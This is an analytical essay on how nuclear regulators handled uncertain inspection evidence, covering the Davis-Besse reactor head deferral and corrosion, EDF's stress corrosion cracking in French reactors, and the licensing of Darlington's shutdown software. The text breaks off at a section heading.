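On 18 February 2001, staff at the Oconee 3 reactor in South Carolina saw small amounts of boric acid around nine of its 69 nozzles. *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (Collins, 2001) recounts that further tests found 47 indications of cracks in those nine. While repairing two of the nozzles, workers found that each had a circumferential crack extending about 165 degrees, nearly halfway around the tube. When engineers went back to the ultrasonic records, they could see both cracks, but one appeared to extend only 59 degrees, which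 showed that ultrasound could detect such cracks but badly underestimate their size.

These were the first circumferential cracks reported in such nozzles at an American pressurised-water reactor. On 3 August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which divided the country's 69 operating reactors of this type into four groups. The ranking used temperature and operating time to estimate how many years of full-power operation it would take each plant to reach the condition of Oconee 3.

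| Group | Reactors | Inspection recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks or leaks already found | 5 | Scan through the wall of every nozzle, for example with ultrasound, by 31 December 2001 |
| Less than 5 years from Oconee 3's condition | 7, including Davis-Besse | At least a qualified visual examination of every nozzle by 31 December 2001 |
| 5 to 30 years | 57 in this group and the next | A visual examination able to detect small deposits, at the next refuelling |
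| More than 30 years | | Nothing beyond existing requirements |

If an operator in the first two groups did not intend to inspect by 31 December, it had to explain why its plant would still meet the regulations. The NRC staff had no technical reason for choosing that date. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), they told the NRC's Inspector General that it gave operators five months to arrange shutdowns and book scarce equipment.

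Inspection results that autumn made it seem more likely that Davis-Besse had cracks. By late November, ten of the most susceptible plants had recently done inspections, and nine had found cracks. Babcock & Wilcox had designed seven of the country's reactors, including Davis-Besse. The other six all had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three of those had circumferential cracks.

### What a qualified visual examination had to show

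The ASME code already required operators to look for leaks on the head at every refuelling, but it let them leave the insulation in place. That check suited larger leaks. A cracked nozzle at Oconee 3 leaked less than a gallon (3.8 litres) a year, while the licence limit for leakage from unidentified sources was one gallon a minute, about half a million times as much. A gallon of coolant with 1,000 parts per million of boron leaves only about 22 grams of boric acid. Collins put the deposits from leaking nozzles at a few grams.

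For a "qualified" visual examination, an operator had to show that coolant from a cracked nozzle would reach the outside of the head at that particular plant. Nozzles fit tightly into their holes, so engineers had to show that a gap would open during operation, because without one a cracked nozzle could look clean. The operator also had to show that insulation, old deposits or anything else would not interfere with detecting a leak.

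"Qualified" meant less here than it did for ultrasonic inspections of welds, because nobody had to pass a blind test. The evidence was closer to a European technical justification. At Oconee 3, all nine nozzles with deposits had crack indications, so deposits were a good sign of cracking, but this did not show that every cracked nozzle leaves a deposit.

Davis-Besse could not show either point for all its nozzles. Its staff had used a remote camera to examine 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Boric acid hid the rest, and the operator, FirstEnergy, attributed the acid to leaking flanges above the head. Nobody had examined four of the nozzles, and the company could not show that these had a gap. Collins added that the camera inspections had lacked the lighting and angles to show small deposits, so they might reveal little or nothing about the nozzles.

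A crust from a leaking flange can cover the few grams of deposit that come from a leaking nozzle, and an inspector cannot easily tell the two apart. Neither the presence nor the absence of visible nozzle deposits on a dirty head is therefore good evidence of whether a nozzle is leaking. The remedy was to wash the head and look again. Workers had to do both through openings of about 130 by 180 mm in the structure above the head, which made the job harder. FirstEnergy had put off improving the access for more than ten years, mainly because of the cost.

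### The draft order and the February compromise

In September 2001 FirstEnergy told the NRC that it would inspect at its next refuelling, then due to begin at the end of March 2002. It argued that the camera inspections, its analysis of crack growth and the industry's findings gave reasonable assurance of safety until then. It also objected that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might strain the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, that specialists and equipment were hard to book, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation.

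The staff were not persuaded. Samuel Collins, who directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, sent up a draft order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December and inspect every nozzle before restarting. The plant's licence forbade any leakage through the pressure boundary, and Collins considered it highly probable that the plant was already leaking. He also assessed the plant against five principles from NRC guidance on risk. It met the first, because it had carried out the inspections required by regulation, but failed the other four, which concerned layers of protection, safety margins, keeping any increase in risk small, and monitoring.

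The order reached the commissioners on 21 November. Six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy sent a list of measures that afternoon. It would shut the reactor down by 16 February 2002, the earliest it could get new fuel. Until then it would lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F (318°C to 314°C), limit maintenance on backup safety systems, give operators extra training, and make one of them responsible for starting emergency cooling.

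On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people favoured going ahead with the order rather than accepting the offer. In the second, everyone agreed that Davis-Besse was unlikely to eject a nozzle or have another significant safety event before 16 February. Collins then spoke to the three dissenters, who did not feel strongly enough to object formally, and dropped the order.

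The interim measures reduced the risk only slightly. Engineers commonly use an activation energy of about 130 kilojoules per mole for crack growth in Alloy 600, which implies that the lower temperature would slow growth by about 16%. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". The staff expected a dedicated operator to reduce the risk significantly, but it later emerged that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the Commission's reply to the Inspector General, maintained that the staff quickly resolved this misunderstanding and that it did not affect their risk assessment.

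The NRC gave one other plant, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, until 19 January. Unlike Davis-Besse, that reactor had been shut down for about a month in the autumn, so its nozzles had spent less time at high temperature.

### The risk estimate

The NRC estimated the yearly chance of core damage by multiplying two numbers. Its staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss-of-coolant accident at 0.02 per year, or one in 50. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027. The result was 5.4 in 100,000 per year, or about one in 18,500.

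Under the NRC's guidance for licence changes, staff would not normally approve an increase in core damage risk of more than one in 100,000 per year. The estimate was over five times that limit and about as large as the plant's entire baseline risk, which analysts had put at between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000 per year. An earlier draft, *Davis-Besse Order* (Hiser, 2001), had used the same guidance to calculate how rare nozzle failures would have to be at the plants in question. With FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, Davis-Besse would have to have fewer than one failure in 270 years. The draft concluded that nobody had an adequate basis for claiming such low rates without a qualified inspection.

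The NRC estimated that the extra seven weeks of operation raised the probability of core damage by 5 in a million. Scaling the yearly figure to the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February gives nearly 7 in a million. Both figures are at least ten times the 5 in 10 million that the agency's guidance suggested for temporary relaxations of a licence. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes a status report of 30 November in which NRC staff acknowledged that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines but denied that it was "undue". Officials later told GAO that the situation was temporary and that the NRC had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed having used the figure of 5 in a million, although it appears in the agency's written assessment.

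On these numbers, a simple comparison of costs favours waiting. If losing a plant costs $3 billion, as the NRC assumed in its diesel file, a risk of 7 in a million amounts to an expected loss of about $21,000, leaving out harm to the public. Replacement power for Davis-Besse cost roughly $550,000 a day during its refuelling in 2000. But the NRC had a duty to ensure adequate protection, whatever the price of electricity. The comparison also depends on the risk estimate, and GAO's consultants pointed out that the staff had not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which was probably large enough to make it of questionable value. The staff had also modelled only one route to an accident, in which a circumferential crack grows until the nozzle breaks off, and had left out corrosion of the head.

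The staff's use of the five principles also changed. In the draft order, the plant met only the first principle. When the staff briefed the commissioners' assistants on 30 November, they expected the plant definitely to meet only the fourth, which requires any increase in risk to be small. By then FirstEnergy had revised its risk assessment and offered an earlier shutdown, but nobody had inspected a nozzle. The NRC did not set out its reasoning in writing until December 2002.

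### What workers found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002, and inspectors scanned all 69 nozzles with ultrasound. The NRC (2002) listed 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine axial cracks went through the wall, the longest measuring 104 mm. The only circumferential crack was about 30 mm long and went halfway through. The cracking was less severe than the staff's conservative estimates.

On 5 March, workers were machining nozzle 3 for repair when the tool suddenly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted and was resting against the flange of its neighbour. The next day they began to remove the nozzle, while others washed boric acid off the head with hot water. The washing exposed a cavity 130 to 180 mm long and 100 to 130 mm wide. It extended through the full 168 mm of structural steel and left only the lining, which was 6 to 10 mm thick and had bulged by about 3 mm. The designers had not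 intended the lining to withstand the reactor's pressure. A smaller cavity, about 6 mm deep, lay behind nozzle 2. Workers removed about 400 kg of boric acid from the head.

NRC analysts later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February before the head failed, although they knew little about the rates of corrosion and cracking. If FirstEnergy had kept to its original date of 31 March, the plant would have run to within about two weeks of the earliest estimated failure. A failure would have caused a loss-of-coolant accident. Going by FirstEnergy's figure for such accidents, the emergency systems would very probably have prevented core damage, but the situation was much more serious than the one the staff thought they were accepting.

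The cavity had been growing for at least four years, so the seven weeks of deferral did not cause it. Earlier industry research had found corrosion rates of up to 100 mm a year. At that rate, seven weeks would add about 14 mm, so an inspection at the end of December would have found almost the same damage. The repairs and replacement power cost about $640 million over a two-year shutdown, including $47 million for a new head.

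### The dispute over the decision

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the decision to let Davis-Besse run past the deadline "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that NRC staff had informally demanded absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of his findings. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to confirm or refute the claim of a financial motive.

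The Commission had a reasonable case. The bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and the order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. Meserve stressed that safety came first. He said the expert staff had agreed unanimously that seven more weeks posed no significant safety concern, and that the inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion the staff did not know about.

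The prediction about cracks deserves credit, but its success is weaker evidence about the risk of ejection, because even if nozzles had been failing at ten times the estimated rate, the plant would have had a 97% chance of getting through those seven weeks without an accident. The unanimous second vote is also weaker support than it appears, because it was about whether an accident was likely, while the draft order's test was whether the NRC had reasonable assurance of safety. People can agree that an accident is unlikely and still lack the assurance that the law requires. The staff had been divided on whether to issue the order.

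The NRC's staff believed that they could not order a shutdown for a breach of the licence without a known leak, and they could not confirm a leak without shutting the plant. GAO called this a Catch-22. Meserve replied that the order rested on reasonable assurance, which does not require absolute proof. But Collins told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve said that no senior colleague remembered Collins raising such doubts. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after inspectors found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The threat still had some effect, since FirstEnergy brought its shutdown forward by six weeks after learning of the draft order.

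The staff also struggled to defend the 31 December deadline. When the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be more dangerous, nobody had a good answer. Because cracks grow gradually, the same objection applies to almost any deadline, but a regulator sets one so that the inspection happens.

The best practical argument for waiting was that the necessary equipment was scarce. One NRC engineer thought the country had only two sets, so an order might have left the plant idle for six weeks until one became available. The shortage would justify a short delay to the ultrasonic scan, but it does not explain why FirstEnergy had not reserved a turn with the equipment after the August bulletin. By 1 November, ten of the twelve plants in the top two groups had completed their inspections or decided to shut down for them before the deadline.

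### What existing methods could have shown

Some of the danger was unknown. Nobody in the United States had reported circumferential cracks in these nozzles before 2001. NRC staff did not fully understand when leaking coolant would flash to steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, and when it would stay wet and corrode the steel. The Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group had assumed that corrosion would be much slower than it was at Davis-Besse.

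The available methods could also miss some damage. Ultrasound could not detect a crack that lay entirely within the weld, so workers used dye to check the weld of one suspicious nozzle. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the smaller cavity, noted that corrosion could apparently begin below the surface of the head, where a visual inspection might miss it.

Workers needed no advanced method to find the main cavity, which they discovered after removing a nozzle and washing the head. A thorough cleaning in 2000 would have given them a good chance of finding it earlier, since it had probably been growing for two years by then. The NRC had already known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979. In 1987 two operators found significant corrosion on their vessel heads, and the next year the agency asked all operators of these reactors to set up programmes to control such corrosion.

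There had also been warning signs at Davis-Besse for years. From late 1998 to May 2001, staff cleaned boric acid off the containment building's air coolers 28 times, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted about a month, but boric acid clogged them hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and they also collected rust particles. Unidentified leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after repairs to a faulty valve. NRC inspectors knew about these signs, but the leakage was well below the limit of one gallon a minute and they thought the company understood the cause. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the main cavity was only 0.025 gallons a minute.

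In 2000 a FirstEnergy employee reportedly showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor vessel head. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant at the time. Staff did not finish cleaning the head during that year's shutdown, but work orders indicated that they had, so an auditor who relied on the paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

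The deferral at Davis-Besse was therefore mainly about cost and schedule. Ultrasonic scanning was imperfect, but the NRC had already recommended it, other plants were using it, and FirstEnergy used it on every nozzle in February. The longer deferral, from 1991 to 2001, is harder to defend because French inspectors were examining nozzles throughout that decade, and American regulators could have required at least an inspection of the bare steel.

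GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions and develop ways to spot declining safety at a plant. The NRC rejected both recommendations, arguing that its guidance was already sufficient and that monitoring for early signs of decline would involve it in managing the plants.

### The 2003 order

On 11 February 2003 the NRC issued Order EA-03-009, which imposed interim inspection requirements on every operator of a pressurised-water reactor because ASME had not yet written adequate code requirements for the nozzles. The order kept the ranking by time and temperature but used it to decide how often each plant had to inspect. In the most susceptible group, operators had to examine the bare metal of the head and test every nozzle, with ultrasound or a surface method, at each refuelling. The middle group could alternate between the head examination and the nozzle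 tests. The least susceptible plants had to examine the bare metal at least every five years and test the nozzles at least every seven.

Some operators could not scan the lower ends of their nozzles as the order required, and in February 2004 the NRC revised the order to focus on the areas around the welds, where stresses were higher. In September 2008 the NRC issued a rule replacing the order with ASME's requirements. The NRC added a condition that ultrasonic procedures, equipment and inspectors must pass blind tests on realistic mock-ups from September 2009. By then, nozzle inspections had been compulsory for more than six years.

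## Stress corrosion cracking in French reactors

France was stricter than the United States about cracked nozzles in the 1990s. In 2021, inspectors at the Civaux 1 reactor found stress corrosion cracks in stainless steel pipes, which engineers had considered resistant to them. The usual ultrasonic method could not measure the cracks, and nobody had a better one ready. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all the country's power reactors, shut a dozen of them and cut out pipe to find out what was wrong. It then developed a new method while other reactors kept running until they could be inspected.

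### The discovery at Civaux

The cracked pipes belong to the safety injection system, which sends borated water into the reactor if the main coolant circuit leaks. They are about 30 cm across, with walls 20 to 30 mm thick. The cracks were between the main circuit and the first valve, where operators cannot isolate a leak. A break there would therefore cause a loss-of-coolant accident and disable part of the system designed to deal with one.

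Civaux 1's ten-yearly inspection began on 21 August 2021. IRSN's *Detection of cracks in pipes of the emergency core cooling system* (2021), a note from the institute that advised the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), reports that EDF tested several injection welds with ultrasound during regular maintenance. EDF was looking for thermal fatigue, in which repeated temperature changes crack the metal, and at first thought it had found some. It cut out the suspect pipe, and its laboratory found stress corrosion instead. A year later, OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, held a hearing on the cracks, where Cédric Lewandowski, who ran EDF's nuclear fleet, said they were 5 to 6 mm deep and went all the way round the pipe (*Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte*, 2022).

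EDF stopped Civaux 2 on 19 November and the two Chooz B reactors in mid-December, according to a chronology by ASN (2022). Together with Civaux 1, these reactors make up the N4 series. Inspectors also found stress corrosion at Penly 1, one of the smaller P'4 reactors, so the problem affected more than one design. EDF reviewed ten years of inspection results from the whole fleet and shut seven more reactors, for a total of twelve.

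Nobody had been looking for stress corrosion in these pipes. Earlier French cases in stainless steel had involved contaminated water, and Lewandowski knew of only one similar find, at Japan's Ohi 3 reactor in 2020. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), a presentation by ASN's director for pressure vessels, calls the discovery accidental. Yves Marignac of the négaWatt institute, an energy think tank, told the hearing that about ten reactors had run for 15 to 20 years with undetected cracks.

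### Why EDF had to cut out pipe

Thermal fatigue cracks are fairly straight, but stress corrosion cracks follow the boundaries between the metal's grains in broken lines and sometimes branch, so they don't send back a clean echo. EDF's technicians moved a simple probe over the weld by hand and did not record the signals. They could report a suspicious echo, but could not tell what kind of crack had caused it or how deep the crack was. Depth mattered a great deal because the critical depth, calculated on cautious assumptions, is only 5 to 7 mm according to Simon.

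EDF first tried to improve the existing procedure. Technicians searched with a 2.25 MHz probe and checked any suspicious echo at 5 and 10 MHz. An echo at the higher frequencies made a crack more likely, but the absence of an echo did not rule one out. *Fissures de corrosion sous contrainte*, a letter ASN sent to EDF in April 2022, pointed out that EDF planned to cut out any weld where the first probe confirmed an earlier indication. The extra scans exposed workers to radiation but could hardly change what EDF did next, so ASN asked EDF to justify them.

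Cutting out welds and examining them in a laboratory gave definite answers, and by 13 July 2022 EDF's laboratory had examined nearly 70 welds from eight reactors. But a reactor cannot run with a section of pipe missing, and it took about six months to obtain all the replacement parts, with the help of Italian foundries and forges. EDF also brought in welders from North America. They used procedures similar to the original ones because there was no time to qualify new ones. The work took place close to the main coolant circuit, where radiation limited how long each person could stay.

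### The improved ultrasonic method

The new probe has 32 small elements that send sound and 32 that receive it. As the probe turns around the pipe, an encoder logs its position at 700 to 1,000 points. Software combines the signals into images, which analysts can study later and show to other experts.

EDF checked the ultrasonic method against the pipe it was cutting out. IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2023) describes 142 comparisons between the ultrasonic results and the crack depths that metallurgists measured on the cut metal. Based on these comparisons, EDF claimed that the method was guaranteed to detect any crack deeper than 2 mm and could measure depth to within 1 mm.

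The test cracks were real, but "guaranteed" is too strong. By February 2024 ASN had counted only 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm in the whole fleet. Even detecting all 54 would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least about 95%.

The method also could not by itself distinguish stress corrosion from a manufacturing flaw, and technicians could not examine some areas because the surfaces were rough or the surroundings cramped. IRSN recommended that EDF follow up doubtful results with a surface examination, which requires getting tools inside the pipe.

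EDF began using the method in reactors in the second half of 2022, before an independent panel had qualified it. A 1999 French order allows this for investigation, so that the operator can collect the data needed for qualification. ASN agreed, but told EDF that it would eventually have to qualify the method and asked for a date. In July 2023 qualification was still under way. By then EDF had used the method on more than 240 welds, according to *Le phénomène de corrosion sous contrainte sur les circuits auxiliaires du CPP*, a presentation by a manager in its nuclear division (Clément, 2023).

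### The order of inspection

EDF's laboratory results suggested that the shape of the pipe mattered most. In some layouts, hot water from the main circuit lies on top of colder water in a horizontal stretch of pipe, which engineers call thermal stratification. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom and stresses the welds. Stratification was more likely in the newer French designs because they had longer injection lines.

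Clément gives EDF's ranking by pipe section. The cold leg is the part of the main circuit that returns cooled water to the reactor vessel, and the heat removal system cools the reactor after it shuts down.

| EDF's rating | Pipe section | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Highly susceptible | Safety injection, cold leg | N4 series (4) |
| Susceptible | Heat removal, intake | N4 series |
| Susceptible | Safety injection, cold leg | P'4 series (12) |
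| Slightly susceptible | Safety injection, cold leg | P4 series (8) |
| Slightly susceptible | Heat removal, intake | Most 900 MW reactors |
| Not susceptible | Safety injection, cold leg | 900 MW reactors |
| Not susceptible | Heat removal | P4 and P'4 series |

In its letter of 26 July, *Découverte de fissures de corrosion sous contrainte sur plusieurs réacteurs du parc* (2022), the regulator ASN called EDF's strategy appropriate. EDF would inspect the most susceptible lines first and finish the whole fleet by the end of 2025. In February it had promised to inspect every affected area by the end of 2023, and in March it had postponed the inspections of nine reactors to 2024.

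ASN thought 2024 was too late for Belleville 2, a P'4 reactor, and it wanted the programme from January 2023 to include lines that EDF considered less susceptible. It also questioned EDF's claim that cracks would grow by no more than 0.5 mm a year, because the models were very sensitive to their inputs and cracks seemed to grow at different speeds at different stages. Unlike the NRC in 1997, ASN required EDF to keep testing its ranking with inspections.

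IRSN suspected that oxygen also played a part. The tanks that supply water to the larger reactors had been open to air since the plants were built, while those at the 900 MW reactors had lost their nitrogen protection only in recent years. The 900 MW reactors' good record might therefore be partly due to less oxygen in their water, as well as to the shape of their pipes. However, EDF rated the P4 reactors only slightly susceptible although they are among the larger ones, which favours the explanation based on pipe shape.

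### Running reactors with possible cracks

The reactors' safety case already covered the rupture of one injection line. EDF calculated what would happen if two broke at once, using realistic rather than deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and concluded that the core of a 1,300 MW reactor would not melt. IRSN did its own calculations and agreed. EDF also calculated how deep a crack the pipes could withstand, but its study for the N4 series did not cover a 6.48 mm deep crack found at Civaux 1, which was already shut down.

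From April 2022, EDF applied special operating rules. Operators had to avoid sudden changes that would strain the pipes, look for damage if one occurred, and watch for small leaks. About half the pipework ran through rooms with fire detectors, which steam from a leak would set off. IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les reacteurs EDF* (2022) notes that, after IRSN's review, EDF agreed to have all fire detectors working at the end of a planned shutdown. IRSN then judged the measures satisfactory, but ASN's inspectors found that some sites had not followed them fully.

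Marignac accused EDF of putting some reactors first to delay the others. EDF had stopped all four N4 reactors as a precaution, but did not stop all twelve P'4 reactors when it found a crack at Penly 1. He blamed pressure on the electricity supply. Later laboratory results put the N4 reactors at higher risk, which gave some technical grounds for treating the two series differently, but EDF did not have those results when it made the choice. ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, did not endorse the accusation, although he agreed that France had too little spare generating capacity to shut several reactors at once for safety reasons. ASN had been warning of this since 2013.

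### The cost

EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* reports French nuclear output of 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) for the year, down 81.7 TWh, or 23%, from 2021. The drop is equivalent to more than six N4 reactors standing idle all year. On 1 November 2022, only 30 of France's 56 reactors were operating (EDF, 2023). S&P Global (2023) attributes the lost output largely to stress corrosion and reports that EDF had to buy back the missing electricity at record prices.

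EDF lost €17.9 billion that year, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* (2023). Stress corrosion caused only part of the loss, because the pandemic had delayed other maintenance and the energy crisis made the missing electricity unusually expensive. Still, the shutdowns cost far more than the lost output and repairs at Davis-Besse. EDF had a strong reason to finish the new method quickly, since each weld it could clear without cutting might bring a reactor back sooner.

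### The deep crack at Penly 1

In December 2022 EDF used the new method on six welds in Penly 1's hot-leg injection lines, which join the main circuit where hot water leaves the reactor vessel. Five showed nothing notable. The sixth gave signals typical of a crack, and X-rays confirmed a defect. EDF removed the weld, and in February 2023 its laboratory found a stress corrosion crack 155 mm long, extending about a quarter of the way round the pipe. At its deepest, the crack went through 23 mm of the 27 mm wall.

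ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2023) records that EDF had considered this line not susceptible, partly because of its geometry. But according to IRSN's *Nouvelles détections de fissures sur des tuyauteries du système d'injection de sécurité* (2023), workers had repaired the weld twice during the plant's construction, first to correct a misalignment and then to correct a flaw in the weld, and these repairs might explain the crack's depth.

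EDF maintained that the pipe would have held under realistic assumptions and that the crack had not affected safety. ASN concluded that no one could demonstrate the pipe's strength any longer, and rated the event level 2 on the seven-level international scale. As at Davis-Besse, the required assurance was missing even if failure was unlikely.

In April 2022 ASN had already told EDF to give repaired welds priority when choosing which welds to cut out, and in October Doroszczuk had warned that cracks might grow faster in them. EDF was searching its manufacturing records for repairs, but it ranked whole lines mainly by shape, so a badly repaired weld on a line with a favourable shape stayed near the bottom of the ranking.

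The extra inspections also exposed a gap in EDF's older thermal fatigue programme, for which it had chosen welds to check by calculating flow and temperature. EDF found fatigue cracks in welds outside that programme, 12 mm deep at Penly 2 and 4 mm deep at Cattenom 3, only because it was looking for stress corrosion.

On 10 March 2023, EDF sent ASN a revised plan that sorted repaired welds by how much the repair was likely to encourage cracking. EDF promised to inspect all the most sensitive welds by the first quarter of 2024, and planned to check 90% of all repaired welds by the end of that year and the rest in 2025. ASN accepted the timetable on 25 April, after discussing two reactors, Nogent 1 and Cruas 2, that had priority welds on two different lines. World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves EDF schedule for weld checks* (2023) adds that EDF introduced further operating measures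 to limit stress on these welds and detect leaks quickly.

EDF largely stopped relying on inspection for the most susceptible lines. By mid-2023, it had replaced them on all four N4 reactors and seven of the twelve P'4 reactors.

### How well the ranking worked

By February 2024 EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm. The lines with thermal stratification had the most cracks, as the ranking predicted, and Clément concluded that the results did not contradict the ranking. But EDF found more cracks on those lines partly because it suspected them and inspected more of their welds.

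The ranking was much worse at predicting crack depth. According to Simon, every crack 6 mm deep or more was in a repaired weld. The stresses left by ordinary welding may stop a crack about a quarter of the way through the wall, and some repairs remove that protection. EDF had ranked the lines by how likely they were to crack at all, while the chance of a break depends more on how deep the cracks get. Simon also reported a few cracks in unrepaired welds without stratification, and said ASN still considered the ranking unconfirmed.

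A small random sample of low-ranked lines would not have been a reliable safeguard. Suppose, hypothetically, that one weld in fifty on these lines has a deep crack. Inspectors who check 30 welds at random have a 55% chance of missing every cracked one (0.98³⁰). If all the cracked welds are among the tenth that builders had repaired, one repaired weld in five is cracked, and inspectors who check 30 repaired welds would miss every cracked one only about 0.1% of the time. EDF could have used its construction records to target repaired welds from the start, although many of them turned out to be sound.

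Starting with the N4 and P'4 reactors was still reasonable. EDF had too few cutting crews, and later too few probes and trained analysts, to examine everything at once, and the reactors it chose first did contain many cracks. The mistake was to treat a line's low rank as evidence that it was sound before anyone had inspected enough of it.

### Cracks in 2025 and 2026

ASN and IRSN merged in 2025 to form a new authority, ASNR. That June, Nuclear Engineering International relayed reports of possible stress corrosion at Civaux 2, in pipes that EDF had already repaired. The price of French electricity for delivery the following year rose from €62.30 to more than €68 per megawatt-hour, then fell back to about €66, according to EnergyMarketPrice (2025).

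Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n'est plus un problème selon l'ASNR* reports that in October 2025 EDF found a crack 2.8 mm deep in a section of heat removal pipe that it had replaced in late 2021. If the new pipe was sound when fitted, the crack grew by an average of about 0.7 mm a year, faster than the 0.5 mm that EDF had given as an upper limit. A measurement error of 1 mm could bring the average just below the limit, but the crack must also have taken some time to start, so it grew faster than the average suggests. ASN's doubts about the limit now look well founded, and new pipe of the same design needs inspecting too.

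EDF has since adopted an American technique in which workers squeeze the pipe with a metal collar, which allows the company to wait for a planned shutdown to replace a cracked section. In January 2026 ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, said that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants. ASNR expected to rule that year on EDF's long-term monitoring plan. Nuclear output recovered to 373 TWh in 2025, according to Boursorama's *Face à la baisse des prix de l'électricité, EDF entame une année* (2026).

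nuclear-news' *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that EDF had extended a shutdown at Gravelines 5 by seven weeks, to 25 January 2027. Gravelines 5 is one of the 900 MW reactors, whose injection lines EDF had rated not susceptible. The item does not identify the type of corrosion, so it is not yet evidence against the ranking.

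## The Darlington shutdown software

In the late 1980s, the Darlington nuclear plant, east of Toronto, had four new reactors whose emergency shutdown systems ran on software. No Canadian nuclear plant had used software for this purpose before, and engineers had no accepted way to verify it. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had nothing comparable to the cut-out pipe that let EDF check its new ultrasonic method against real cracks. The AECB held up the licence until inspectors had compared the code with the software's requirements. It then let the plant run on condition that the owner, Ontario Hydro, redesign the software to a standard that nobody had yet written.

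### Two shutdown systems and a late objection

Each reactor has two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a gadolinium solution into the water around the fuel channels. In each system, three computers check readings such as neutron flux, pressure and coolant flow against set limits 15 to 20 times a second. If two of the three detect a dangerous condition, the reactor shuts down. The two systems use different computers and programming languages, so that one mistake is less likely to disable both.

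Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had expected software to be cheaper and easier to change than hardware, and predicted it would save C$1 million. In June 1982 the AECB did not object in principle but asked them to keep the system as simple as earlier designs.

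In 1985 an AECB audit found that the developers had not always followed their own plan, and the board objected that they had begun coding before issuing the specification. It accepted Ontario Hydro's corrections in February 1986. A year later, AECB staff could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. The board then hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario, who concluded in September 1987 that the software was not good enough for safety-critical use. Another AECB audit of quality assurance had found no major faults that June. The two findings are compatible because the June auditors mainly checked compliance with procedures, while Parnas judged whether the software was adequate.

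Parnas recommended a rewrite. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good test record and imitated a proven hardware system at the Bruce plant, and that a rewrite might introduce new errors. In November 1988, the utility's internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards. By January 1989, the two sides had reached an impasse.

### Why testing could not settle the question

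Ontario Hydro had tested the software extensively. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Kurt Asmis, who directed the AECB division responsible for accepting it, explains why tests reveal less about software than about physical structures. If a reactor's containment building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can assume that it will also withstand lower pressures. Tests of software don't support this kind of inference, because a program can respond correctly to two nearly identical inputs and wrongly to one between them. Spare copies don't help, since they repeat the same error, and programmers working independently tend to make related mistakes.

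Random testing can still put a limit on how often a program fails, by the same arithmetic as NASA's test with 29 specimens. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of demands, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that a program fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Darlington's target was for each system to be unavailable less than one-thousandth of the time. If that is treated as a failure rate per demand, testers would need about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, the number needed rises by more than half, from 30,000 to about 47,000 for the stricter rate. If programmers then fix the fault, the program has changed, and a strict tester would restart the count.

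Each trial also has to resemble a real emergency, in which many readings change together over several minutes, because the program stores earlier readings and its response depends on them. At ten minutes a trial, 30,000 trials would take 208 days on one test rig. More rigs would shorten this, but nobody has records of thousands of reactor accidents to base realistic trials on.

Ontario Hydro added random testing on Parnas's advice, but he remained dissatisfied with it. During a visit to the plant, he asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy. Staff were processing the results by hand and had fallen several months behind. A trial counts as failure-free only after somebody has checked its output.

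### Comparing the code with its requirements

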